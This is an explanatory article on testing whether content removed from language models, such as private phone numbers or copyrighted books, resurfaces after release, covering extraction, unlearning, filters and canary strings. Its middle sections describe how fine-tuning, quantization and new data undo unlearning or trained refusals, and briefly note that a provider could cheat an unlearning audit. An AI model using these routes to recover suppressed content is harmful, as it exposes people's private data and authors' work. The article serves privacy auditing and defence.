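# Checking Released Language Models for Sensitive Content That Was Removed

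## What does it mean to check a released model for content that was removed?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text, which adjusts the billions of numbers called its weights. Some of that text contains content the model should not reproduce, such as a private phone number, chapters of a copyrighted novel, or technical details about a dangerous virus. A developer who learns of such content can retrain the model without it, alter the trained model, or block the content before it reaches the user. Checking a released model means finding out whether the content has returned in the model's outputs once the public is using it. Such a return is called a resurfacing.

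Phone numbers are a convenient small example, and real cases were reported in 2026. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls and messages between August and October from strangers trying to reach an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. Where Fernando could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, and in one case ChatGPT. Gizmodo (2026) mentioned a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls for the same reason. The calls alone do not establish that the numbers come from training data, which Gizmodo mentioned as a common assumption. A model can also make up a number that happens to belong to somebody, or copy one from a web page it has just looked up, and each of these faults needs a different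 fix.

### Memorization and extraction

Suppose a model's training data included a web page from an old trade directory that lists a plumber, since retired, with her seven-digit phone number. Memorization means that the model stores particular training text or facts in a way that lets someone recover them. If the model has memorized the plumber's number, it assigns the right digits an unusually high probability when given her name and the words that came before the number on the page. The weights store the number only as this tendency, not as anything resembling a directory entry. Extraction means getting the model to output what it has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers take a 100-token training passage (a token is a word or part of a word), give the model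 the first 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with the other 50 exactly.

A little arithmetic shows why the two ideas come apart. The probability that a model produces a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Treat each digit of the plumber's number as one token:

P(number | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each correct digit a probability of about 10%, so a particular seven-digit number has a probability of about one in ten million. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 99% will print the full number about 93% of the time. At 50% per digit, the probability of the full number is 1 in 128. This is about 78,000 times the probability from guessing, so the model has clearly stored something about the number, but a tester who asks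 only once will almost certainly see a wrong number.

In real models, the gap between what is memorized and what queries can reveal can be far larger. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, on passages from books. For one book, a generation probability just above 10⁻²⁷ was enough to support a claim that a passage was memorized, although no feasible number of queries would produce that passage. Failing to extract content is therefore no evidence that it is absent.

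A successful attempt can also mislead, because a prompt can draw out text that the model never saw in training. Cooper and colleagues tested a published method that searches for a prompt to draw out a known quotation. On an older Llama model, it produced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model's training ended. Reproducing a text is therefore evidence of memorization only if the model does it more readily than with comparable text it never saw.

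### Three remedies and what each leaves in the weights

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. Unlearning is exact when the developer retrains the model without the forget set, and approximate otherwise.

Retraining from scratch without the directory page gives the cleanest result, because a page that was not in the data cannot have influenced the weights. But retraining a large model is extremely expensive and throws away all the earlier training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes procedures that give the same guarantee with less retraining, but the developer must build them in before the first training run. The paper avoids the phrase "exact unlearning" because readers may take it to mean perfect forgetting. The guarantee covers only the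 records that someone identified and deleted, so the model keeps whatever it learned from other records.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, for example by further training that makes the model less likely to produce the forget set. This takes much less computation but leaves an unknown amount of the forget set's influence in the weights. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of how data protection rights apply to machine learning, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) note that approximate methods may leave residual effects and that there is no standard way to verify the erasure. They add that the model tends to get worse as the developer removes more data, which gives the developer a reason to remove less. Bogen and colleagues class most of the methods that developers apply to chatbots and other generative models as suppression, which stops a model from saying something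 that its weights still hold. On that view, the usual unlearning update is similar to a filter in that it leaves the content in the weights.

Blocking at the output leaves the weights unchanged. A filter checks each answer and withholds it if the plumber's number appears. Bogen and colleagues point out that the developer may have to keep the number in order to recognise it. The filter is also part of the service rather than the model, so anyone who downloads a model with published weights gets no filter unless they build one.

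### Removing a record and preventing an output

Bogen and colleagues' central argument is that removing a record from the training data and keeping information out of the outputs are separate goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a filter can hide the plumber's number from every user while the weights still give it a high probability.

A developer can delete every page that contains a particular phone number, retrain from scratch, and still have a model that could print it, because the model has seen other phone numbers and will compose one when asked. This should be rare for a particular seven-digit number, but it is much less rare for text that follows a pattern or exists in several versions. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this on models of up to 2.8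 billion weights. They collected 50-token sequences that a model could finish word for word when given the first half, deleted those sequences from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still finished about 40% of them. In many cases, a near-duplicate or a shorter overlapping fragment had survived the deletion. Other sequences, such as a run of counting, were so regular that a model could work them out. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly overlapped these sequences, the share fell to about 1%.

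That drop suggests that most of the 40% came from a forget set that was too narrow, and much less from some unexplained effect of retraining. But it is hard to make the set wide enough when nobody knows where the copies are. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because he appears in people's own photographs, such as those they take at Disney World.

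Users can also supply part of the missing content. In another of the paper's examples, a developer retrains a model without one person's records, and a user then types in that person's address and other details. The model infers something about the person's health from what it learned about similar people, even though no record of the person is left to delete.

Which goal matters depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that a company used her data without consent wants the model trained without her record, which a filter can't achieve. The plumber may only want the calls to stop. The goal also affects how a tester should interpret a result. If the number appears after retraining, either the deletion was incomplete or the model guessed, and the tester needs a reference model (one trained without the forget set) to measure how often guessing alone would produce it. If a filter is in place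 and the number doesn't appear, the test doesn't show whether the weights still encode it.

### One removal, from complaint to later versions

The plumber's case might begin when she complains that strangers keep calling about leaking pipes, and that one of them sent her a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Or the company might have found her number first through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce output it shouldn't.

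The developer first has to work out what the model holds about her, which is difficult. Grasshoff and colleagues call measuring the influence of one training record on a model an open problem. They cite guidance from the French data protection authority, the CNIL, that in general it does not seem possible today to identify a particular person within a model. Searching the training data for her is not enough either, because a model fails to memorize much of what it trains on and can produce things that were not in the data. A more modest but practical approach is to switch off web search, ask the model for her number in a range of ordinary ways, and count how often the number appears.

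The developer next decides what to include in the forget set. The directory page belongs in it, but copies on other sites, the same number with a country code, and an old advertisement that misspells her name might belong in it too. If the developer leaves these out, the number may remain in the model. Deleting every trade directory would be safer for her, but the model would lose a good deal of harmless knowledge about which tradespeople do which repairs.

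A sensible developer would then probably use all three remedies, starting with the fastest: a filter within days, an unlearning update in the next minor version, and exclusion of the pages the next time it trains a model from scratch. Before releasing the updated version, the developer runs an extraction test, a fixed and repeatable set of queries that tries to recover the listed content. If the number never appears and the version ships, the developer can then learn something from four kinds of check, each of which addresses a different question.

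| Check | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted canaries: artificial secrets that the developer puts in the training data | How readily does this training process memorize a rare string, and does the unlearning method get rid of one? | Whether the model holds a given real person's data |
| Repeated extraction tests | Can these queries draw the listed content out of this version? | Other wordings, and content that nobody listed |
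| Outside reports | Has the content reached somebody beyond the company? | How often this happens, and whether silence means anything |
| Live output matching | Is the listed content in the answers going out now? | Paraphrases, and copies of the model that run elsewhere |

Canaries need the most advance planning, because the developer has to plant them before training begins. The developer knows exactly what the secret was and that it existed nowhere else, so a recovered canary is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Canaries do little to help the plumber directly. As Grasshoff and colleagues observe, a measure of a model's overall tendency to leak may not answer one person's request, and a company that only runs someone else's model has no training data to plant them in.

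Outside reports, by contrast, concern real people and real text, and they arrive by accident. Fernando learned that a chatbot was giving out his phone number when an annoyed pharmacy customer sent him a screenshot. Researchers look more systematically. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes continuing work by the doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others.

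### After release day

The clean result on release day was weaker evidence of removal than it seemed, even for the version the team tested. Suppose the unlearning update cut the probability of the plumber's number appearing to 1 in 100,000 per answer, which is still a hundred times the probability of guessing it. A team that runs 1,000 queries then has a 99% chance of never seeing the number. If users ask similar questions a million times, the model will print it about ten times, unless the filter catches it.

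The result is even weaker evidence about later versions. Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure as a fixed combination of a particular model, a rule for choosing words from its probabilities, a set of prompts, a score, and a rule for interpreting the score. A result holds for that combination. Further training changes the model, and so does quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. A new default setting can change how the model chooses its words. Rewriting the filter changes what reaches the user even if the weights stay the same.

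The developer also can't assume that an update on an unrelated subject is harmless. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model that had unlearned hazardous biological knowledge regained its ability to answer questions about it after further training on unrelated, benign material. If the plumber's number left a trace in the weights, a later update meant to improve the model's French could conceivably strengthen that trace, and the people working on the update would not think to check for it.

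A model can also have many later versions. Grasshoff and colleagues describe continually updated models as a branching graph in which each model depends on its predecessors and, indirectly, on their data. Other companies may have built products on a version from before the fix, possibly without the plumber or the original developer knowing. Testing the repaired version cannot show whether the models in those products still contain the number, and checking the original developer's next release means running the queries again on it.

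## Why does removed content come back?

An unlearning update usually leaves the plumber's number in the weights and makes the model less likely to print it. The number can return if something weakens that suppression, and two routine steps can do so: training the model further, and quantizing it. Retraining from scratch without the directory page avoids this problem, but a copy of the page can slip into the next set of training data, or the model can read the number on a web page while it is answering. Each route starts with an event that the developer can watch for, such as an update or a new search feature. (Testers can sometimes recover unlearned content just by rephrasing a question, but in that case nothing about the model has changed.)

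Most of the evidence comes from research models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The main exception is the work on customer fine-tuning.

### Further training on harmless material

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether fine-tuning on harmless text could undo unlearning, an effect they call benign relearning. They made two open models of 7 and 8 billion weights unlearn a collection of texts related to biological and cyber attacks. They then fine-tuned the models on general background from public articles, after checking that it did not directly answer any of the test questions. Another model graded the answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent,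 which runs the usual training step in reverse on the forget set. It rose to 6.2 after the harmless fine-tuning, close to the score before unlearning.

Part of that rise may come from the model regaining ordinary fluency, because the sample answer the paper prints from the unlearned model is close to gibberish. Another of the paper's experiments is harder to explain by fluency. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model until it had memorized an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model again produced some of the original wording. Those facts can't teach a model the novel's exact sentences, so the weights must still have held them.

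A simple experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how removed content can come back. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it only on text that stopped at "Anthony". As the model became more likely to write "Anthony", it also became more likely to write "Mark" next, although "Mark" never appeared in the new training text. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the link between them.

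Whether the pair came back depended on how strongly its two parts were linked. After the longest round of fine-tuning, it came back in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original data, but it never came back if it had appeared only once. If real data behave the same way, a phone number repeated on many websites is more likely to return than one that appeared on a single page.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that whether later training brings removed content back depends more on the form of its sentences than on their subject. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a 7-billion-weight model trained on the full benchmark unlearn ten of the authors, then tested whether it could still give their full names. They compared two sets of fine-tuning data. The first asked other questions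 about the forgotten authors, such as where each was born, and included their full names. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same wording as the test questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set never brought the names back, while fine-tuning on the second did so within a few updates.

To see why, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into two parts. "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is" forms a template that many answers share, and the name itself follows. They measured the model's average loss on each part, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability:

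loss ratio = average loss on the template ÷ average loss on the name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the update was suppressing the template more than the name. In the plumber's case, the model would become very unlikely to begin an answer with "The phone number for", but if it did, her digits would still be fairly likely to follow. A later update might train the model on answers such as "The phone number for our Leeds branch is", followed by a number. That would make the opening likely again, and the model could then go on to give the plumber's digits.

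TOFU probably exaggerates the effect, since its questions follow a few rigid patterns. But the researchers also re-examined an earlier benchmark that had linked the return of removed content to subject matter, and found that the amount of training had differed between the sets of text it compared. With equal training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much removed content as text about Harry Potter did. Subject is therefore a poor guide to which updates are safe. The finding also suggests that paraphrasing the forget set in many different forms before unlearning it may help. When the researchers did this, the names did not come back after 50 steps of unlearning, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

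Fine-tuning on general-purpose data can bring back removed content. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) fine-tuned an unlearned 8-billion-parameter model for 50 steps on 200 examples from a public dataset of everyday instructions. The model's accuracy on questions it was meant to forget rose from 0.028 to 0.436, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Resistance to one kind of fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods. Methods that push the model's outputs away from its original answers were generally more resistant to later training that included part of the forget set, while methods that scramble the model's internal representation of the content were more resistant to training on unrelated tasks. A developer who wants to rely on an unlearning update therefore has to rerun the extraction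 test after any further training, even on data unrelated to the removed content.

### Rounding the weights

Developers commonly train a model at 16 bits per weight and then quantize it to 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, each weight can take at most 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and the unlearning update moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to most of the weights that the update altered, the 4-bit versions of the original and updated models will be almost the same. At 8 bits, the permitted values would be less than 0.006 apart, and the two weights would stay distinct. Unlearning updates are prone to this problem because developers try to keep them small to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

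Khan and Sohel report a model that passes a check for removed content at 16 bits but fails it at 4. They used unlearning methods to remove 20 of TOFU's invented authors from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. With gradient ascent, accuracy on questions about the removed authors was 0.028 at 16 bits and 0.262 after simulated rounding to 4 bits. With another method, accuracy was lower at 16 bits, at 0.008, but rose to 0.151 after rounding. Accuracy on the other authors hardly changed.

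Their explanation is about how steeply the loss on the forget set changes around the unlearned weights. For a total rounding error of size δ:

change in loss ≤ κδ + (L/2)δ²

Here κ is the slope of the loss at the unlearned weights, and L limits how quickly that slope can change. If the slope is steep, a small error could undo the unlearning. But the inequality only sets a maximum, so it does not show that rounding will push the model back toward the forgotten answers rather than further away.

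The result also depends heavily on the set-up. The researchers had made the model forget the authors by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Their simulation rounded the adapter's weights. When they merged the adapter into the model and quantized the merged model to 4 bits with standard software, the forgotten content did not return. The score for gradient ascent fell from 0.070 to 0.014.

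Real 8-bit quantization did bring back a little of the removed content, raising the same score from 0.070 to 0.110. But the paper calls 8-bit rounding harmless, because every method scored zero in the 8-bit simulation. Several of those methods had removed almost nothing and scored around 0.6 at 16 bits. Harmless rounding would have left their scores near 0.6, so the simulation probably broke the model's answers.

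*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) provides stronger evidence from tests on 7-billion-weight models. One test measured how closely a model reproduced text from the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 99.7. An unlearning method called SimNPO reduced its score to 0, but quantizing the resulting model to 4 bits raised the score to 71.27. Quantization barely changed a reference model's score, from 14.45 to 14.00, so it was not simply making models better at guessing. The score of 0 might have been a warning, since a model that had never seen the text would score higher.

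The same paper introduces an unlearning method with which quantization restored much less of the removed content. The method stops training once the words to be forgotten no longer dominate the plausible alternatives. Its score on the books was 0.90 before quantization and 0.87 after. On news articles the score rose from 1.10 to 5.79, still well below the reference model's 20. The method did more damage in the news test, where the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 54.90 to 23.14.

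Khan and Sohel also propose a method that trains the model to forget under simulated rounding. The model's score on the forgotten questions stayed at or below about 0.045 at every precision they tested, but its accuracy on questions about the authors it should have remembered was also only 0.045, compared with 0.521 for gradient ascent. A model that can answer almost nothing will pass any test of forgetting. The paper presents the method as proof that forgetting can survive rounding, rather than as something to deploy.

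The outcome varies so much with the method and the software that a developer can't infer the result at one precision from the result at another, and has to test the exact version it serves. Anyone who downloads published weights can quantize them without training the model further, so a developer who publishes weights should also test the common formats before release.

### New training data

A developer who has retrained without the directory page can still bring its contents back later, because the next training set is rarely just the old one with that page removed. The developer may collect web pages again, and an archive or a rival directory may still list the plumber's number. A slightly altered copy could be enough, as with the retrained models that still completed many deleted passages because near-duplicates remained in the training data.

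Removing one person's data can also expose somebody else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, once each. They ran 25,000 fixed prompts and collected every inserted address that the model produced. They then deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL on the rest. The new model didn't produce the deleted addresses, but it produced others in response to the same prompts. They had to delete and retrain four times before no new addresses appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

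Two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models, so a few new addresses might have appeared even without a deletion. To check this, the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than the models trained without one. The original model had already given the addresses that appeared after a deletion a higher probability than those that never appeared. Borkar and colleagues think that the most strongly memorized addresses had kept the next most strongly memorized ones from appearing.

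Nobody had removed the newly exposed addresses before, so strictly speaking they did not resurface. The effect still matters for testing, because an extraction test that checks only for the plumber's number would pass even if the model had started printing an electrician's.

Adding training data can also expose sensitive content. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses in the training data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. The older addresses also became easier to extract, in one case by a factor of more than seven.

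The researchers also trained a model in stages and tested it after each one. They could not extract some addresses soon after the model had seen them, but could do so later, after it had trained on other people's addresses. Other addresses could be extracted at one stage, not at a later one, and then again after that. The trigger was usually a shared name, such as another John in a later batch of data. The researchers took 177 addresses that had become extractable late, removed any text with matching names from the batch just before that happened, and trained again. Only 10 of the addresses still became extractable.

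A clean result for the plumber can therefore stop being valid when the developer trains the model on a different directory, especially one that lists people with the same surname. Before training on new data, the developer should search it for everything in the forget set. After training, the developer should run an extraction test that covers more people than those who have complained.

### Customer fine-tuning

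Some developers let customers fine-tune their commercial models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how this can affect protections for copyrighted books. The developers had relied on suppression rather than unlearning, mainly by training the models not to reproduce long passages and by filtering the outputs.

The researchers measured how much of each book the models reproduced across many generated answers. They counted every word that fell within a matching run of at least five words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of about 7% of each book over 81 books, and no matching run was longer than 26 words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a task that would suit a commercial writing assistant. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single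 runs of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on one novelist's work brought back text by more than 30 other authors.

The percentages make the typical case look worse than it is. Fine-tuning on one author and testing on others gave an average of 48.5%, but about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, some of which are probably common phrases. The results for certain books are much harder to dismiss. GPT-4o reproduced almost 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

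Liu and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuning had released text already in the weights. With *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on a modern novelist's work, while machine-written stories had little effect. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the original training data and the machine-written stories were not, which suggests that fine-tuning on text the model was already trained on reactivates other memorized text.

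The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published both before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Before that training, the model reproduced up to 92% of a tested book. Assistant training cut the share reproduced to 10–25%, and fine-tuning raised it again to 50–80%.

Gemini's output filter still blocked some passages after the fine-tuning, which lowered the model's scores. This is an advantage of filters over trained refusals, because a customer's fine-tuning changes the weights but not the filter, as long as the model still runs on the developer's servers. Screening the customer's training data is a weaker safeguard. Yoon and colleagues point out that a screen for sensitive subjects would miss harmless-looking examples that share the forget set's sentence patterns.

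A developer that hosts a customer's version of the model can run the extraction test on that version before putting it into service. The developer can't do this when customers download the weights, but before release it can fine-tune a few copies on ordinary data and see whether the removed content returns.

### Content supplied while the model is answering

A model can also output content that its weights do not hold, because it also uses the text in its context. This includes the user's message and may include uploaded documents, search results and notes saved from earlier conversations. If the plumber's old directory page is still online, a chatbot with web search can find it and copy her number, no matter how thoroughly the developer retrained the model.

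Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a model can regain dangerous knowledge from a user's description, even after perfect unlearning. They imagine a model that has unlearned the concept of a tiger but keeps the concepts of cats, stripes and size, which it needs to reason about other animals. If a user describes a tiger as a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Unlearning tigers more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the model is already equivalent to one that never saw a tiger. Removing the concepts of cats and stripes as well would ruin the model for legitimate questions. The paper calls this process ununlearning and concludes that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. It reports no experiment and explicitly leaves privacy aside.

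The argument applies better to some content than to other content. A capable model can work out a dangerous method from related chemistry, so deleting the documents that describe the method may achieve little. But a model can't work out a plumber's phone number from her name and trade, so somebody has to supply the digits. For her, the useful remedy may be to exclude the page that lists her number from the chatbot's search results or to filter the answers. Hu and colleagues raise the possibility that related text in the context might also revive suppressed content, as fine-tuning does, but they did not test it.

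A tester can find out whether removed content is coming from the model's weights or from search, documents or memory by asking the same questions with those three features switched on and then with all of them off. If the content appears only when search is on, another unlearning update probably won't help. The developer will know when it adds a search tool or a memory feature, but it may not know when a website republishes the content, so this check has to run on a schedule as well as after each release.

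| Trigger | What changed | Check to rerun | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any further training, on any subject | The suppression weakened, and the content was still in the weights | The full extraction test, on the new version | Small research models only |
| A change in numerical precision | Rounding cancelled or disturbed the unlearning update | The same extraction test, on the exact quantized version | Small research models only, and not in every set-up |
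| New or edited training data | Copies returned, or other people's data became extractable | A search of the new data for the forget set, then an extraction test with a wider list of people | Small research models only |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Trained refusals weakened | The extraction test, on the customer's version or on sample fine-tuned copies, plus live output matching | Large commercial models, with suppressed books that nobody had unlearned |
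| A new search, document or memory feature, or a page that returns to the web | The context changed, and the weights may be clean | The extraction test with these features on and then off, plus live output matching | Argument only, with no experiment |

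## What can planted canary strings show?

The plumber's number is hard to test because the developer doesn't know how many copies the training data contained, how strongly the model memorized them, or how often the model would print the right digits by luck. A canary avoids most of this uncertainty because the developer invents the secret, such as a random four-digit code after a made-up name, and decides how many times to plant it.

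People also use "canary string" for a unique code that publishers put in a document so that developers can find the document and leave it out of training. "Marker string" is a clearer name for this code. The code isn't secret, so a model that prints it has not revealed anything private.

### Scoring a planted secret

The usual score for a canary comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they gave the model the start of the sentence and the first few digits, it completed the number. To measure this tendency, they proposed the following procedure:

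1. Write a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is ___".
2. Fill the blank with a value drawn at random, and keep a record of it.
3. Insert the sentence in the training data, with some canaries appearing once and others many times.
4. Train the model exactly as for the real product.
5. Compute the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each possible value, and sort the values from most to least likely.

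The true value's place in that list is its rank, and its exposure, in bits, is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. Because the developer chose the code at random, a model never trained on it is equally likely to rank it anywhere among the 10,000.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure (bits) | Chance that an unmemorized code ranks this high or higher |
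|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

An unmemorized code typically scores about 1 rather than 0, and each further bit halves the probability of scoring that high by luck.

False alarms are more likely when the developer tests many codes. If a rank in the top 10 counts as an alarm, one unmemorized code triggers it 0.1% of the time, but among 200 unmemorized codes the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Acting only when two or more codes reach the top 10 reduces this chance to just under 2%. The developer can also generate another 200 codes in the same way, keep them out of training, and check how many reach the top 10 by chance.

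A model may not print a planted secret even if the secret has high exposure. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the planted number began with 2, and the most likely first digit was 0, so always choosing the most likely next digit would have produced a different number. Exposure can therefore reveal memorization that an extraction test would miss. However, a tester needs the model's probabilities to compute exposure, and many chatbots do not show them to outsiders.

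The same paper applied the method to Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests endings for sentences in emails. Its model had trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted phrases of random words, each repeated between 1 and 10,000 times, and trained the model on about a billion sequences. The rarest phrases showed no sign of memorization. A phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10 bits, far too low for the researchers to extract it. Smart Compose's model was tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about models today. But the developer could use such results to choose safer training settings before release.

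### Following an unlearning update

The same score can track a removal. Suppose that, before training, the developer invents 300 directory entries, each with a name, a trade and a random code, and randomly divides them into three groups. The developer includes the first two groups in the training data, later puts only the first in the forget set, and keeps the third out of training entirely. The developer scores all 300 entries before and after the unlearning update, and again at every later version.

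| Group | Before the update | After a successful update | What a change in a later version could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, then forgotten | High exposure | Same spread of scores as the never-planted group | A rise suggests that the suppression has weakened |
| Planted and kept | High exposure | Still high | A fall suggests general damage or ordinary forgetting |
| Never planted | Median near 1 | Median near 1 | A rise suggests that the codes have leaked into the training data |

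The comparison with the never-planted codes matters because a score can also be too low. Some unlearning methods lower the forgotten text's probability so much that a code could end up near the bottom of the list, with an exposure close to 0. A model that had never seen the codes would scatter them throughout the list. If most of the forgotten codes are at the bottom, anyone who can see the probabilities can find them by looking for the least likely candidates.

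Exposure is well suited to detecting one of the failures that Yoon and colleagues found, in which unlearning suppressed the opening of an answer more than the name that followed. All the candidates share the same opening, so its probability doesn't affect their ranking. The score depends on the digits that follow, which a later update could bring back.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested unlearning methods with a similar random split. In each run, they trained a model on a random half of a pool of data batches plus other data, then made it unlearn that half. An auditor examined the finished model and guessed which batches it had unlearned and which it had never been trained on. If the unlearning were perfect, the auditor could do no better than chance.

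The auditor's success gives a lower bound on a number called ε. Under a guarantee of ε, no observation is more than e^ε times as likely with the unlearned model as with a suitably retrained one, or the reverse. An ε of 0.1 allows a difference of about 10%, while an ε of 50 allows a factor of more than 10²¹, which is practically no protection. For methods with a mathematical guarantee, the auditor could establish only very small lower bounds. For methods without one, including gradient ascent, the lower bound often exceeded 50 or 60.

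This is strong evidence against the methods as tested, but the tests used small images and Shakespeare's text. The audit also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which a developer could hardly afford with a leading model, and it tests an unlearning method rather than one released model. The test with 300 directory entries requires only one training run but gives a less precise result.

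A larger set of forgotten canaries is more likely to include a failure. If an update fails on 5% of them, a set of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one failure, and a set of 100 has a chance of over 99%. The team that carries out the unlearning should not know which records are canaries, or it could remove those more thoroughly than the rest. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can cheat on a related check, in which testers plant hidden triggers in the training data.

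### What else changes a canary's score

Although Carlini and colleagues reported that the exact format of the planted sentence made little difference, other choices matter a great deal. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted canaries while fine-tuning open models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on tasks that included rewriting emails, sorting bank customers' questions by topic, and operating a computer from screenshots.

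In this kind of fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each example's target answer from its input. The researchers always put the secret code in the answer but varied whether and how it appeared in the input. Visible codes appeared in full, redacted codes were left out, and encoded codes appeared in another form, such as a binary number. At test time, they hid the code and measured its exposure given the rest of the input, such as the customer's name.

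The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the bank task. With redacted codes, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 bits by 16 appearances. With visible codes, it was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances, barely above chance. The model had learned to copy the code from the input, and when the researchers put a different code there, it copied that one every time. A model that read screenshots behaved similarly. Its median exposure for visible codes was only 1.39 bits after 128 appearances, even though canaries then made up 46% of the training examples.

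Encoded codes generally scored in between, and harder encodings tended to score higher. In one screenshot test, reversing blocks of characters gave median scores of 1.2 to 1.9. Reversing the whole eight-character part of the code and also shifting each character four places along the alphabet raised the median to 8.76. Redacting the code gave a median of 14.29, the maximum for that test.

A developer who plants only visible codes could therefore find nothing and wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning is safe for other records. The right design depends on the real data. If a customer types a phone number and the assistant repeats it, a visible canary is a fair model of that conversation. If the assistant gives a number that appears nowhere in the input, a redacted canary is closer. The plumber's directory page is also more like the redacted case, because nothing earlier on the page reveals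 her number. But her page was in the original training data, and the study's claims cover only fine-tuning.

If the tester leaves the code visible to the model, the model can print it without having memorized it. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the code visible, hidden, and replaced by another, and reporting exposure separately from whether the model printed the code.

Their findings on dose, the number of times a canary appears, were less surprising. In a 1.7-billion-weight model, redacted codes had a median exposure of about 4 after eight appearances. After 16, they reached the maximum exposure, and the model often printed them in full. This makes it hard to apply a canary's score to a real person's data. A developer who doesn't know whether the plumber's number appeared twice or 20 times can't tell which canaries to compare it with. Planting canaries at several doses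 at least shows how quickly the risk grows with repetition.

The effect of placement was harder to predict, because it depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers often shrink it as training proceeds. The researchers planted canaries eight times each in the bank task, in the first, middle or last fifth of training, and found these median exposures:

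| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Shrinking | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

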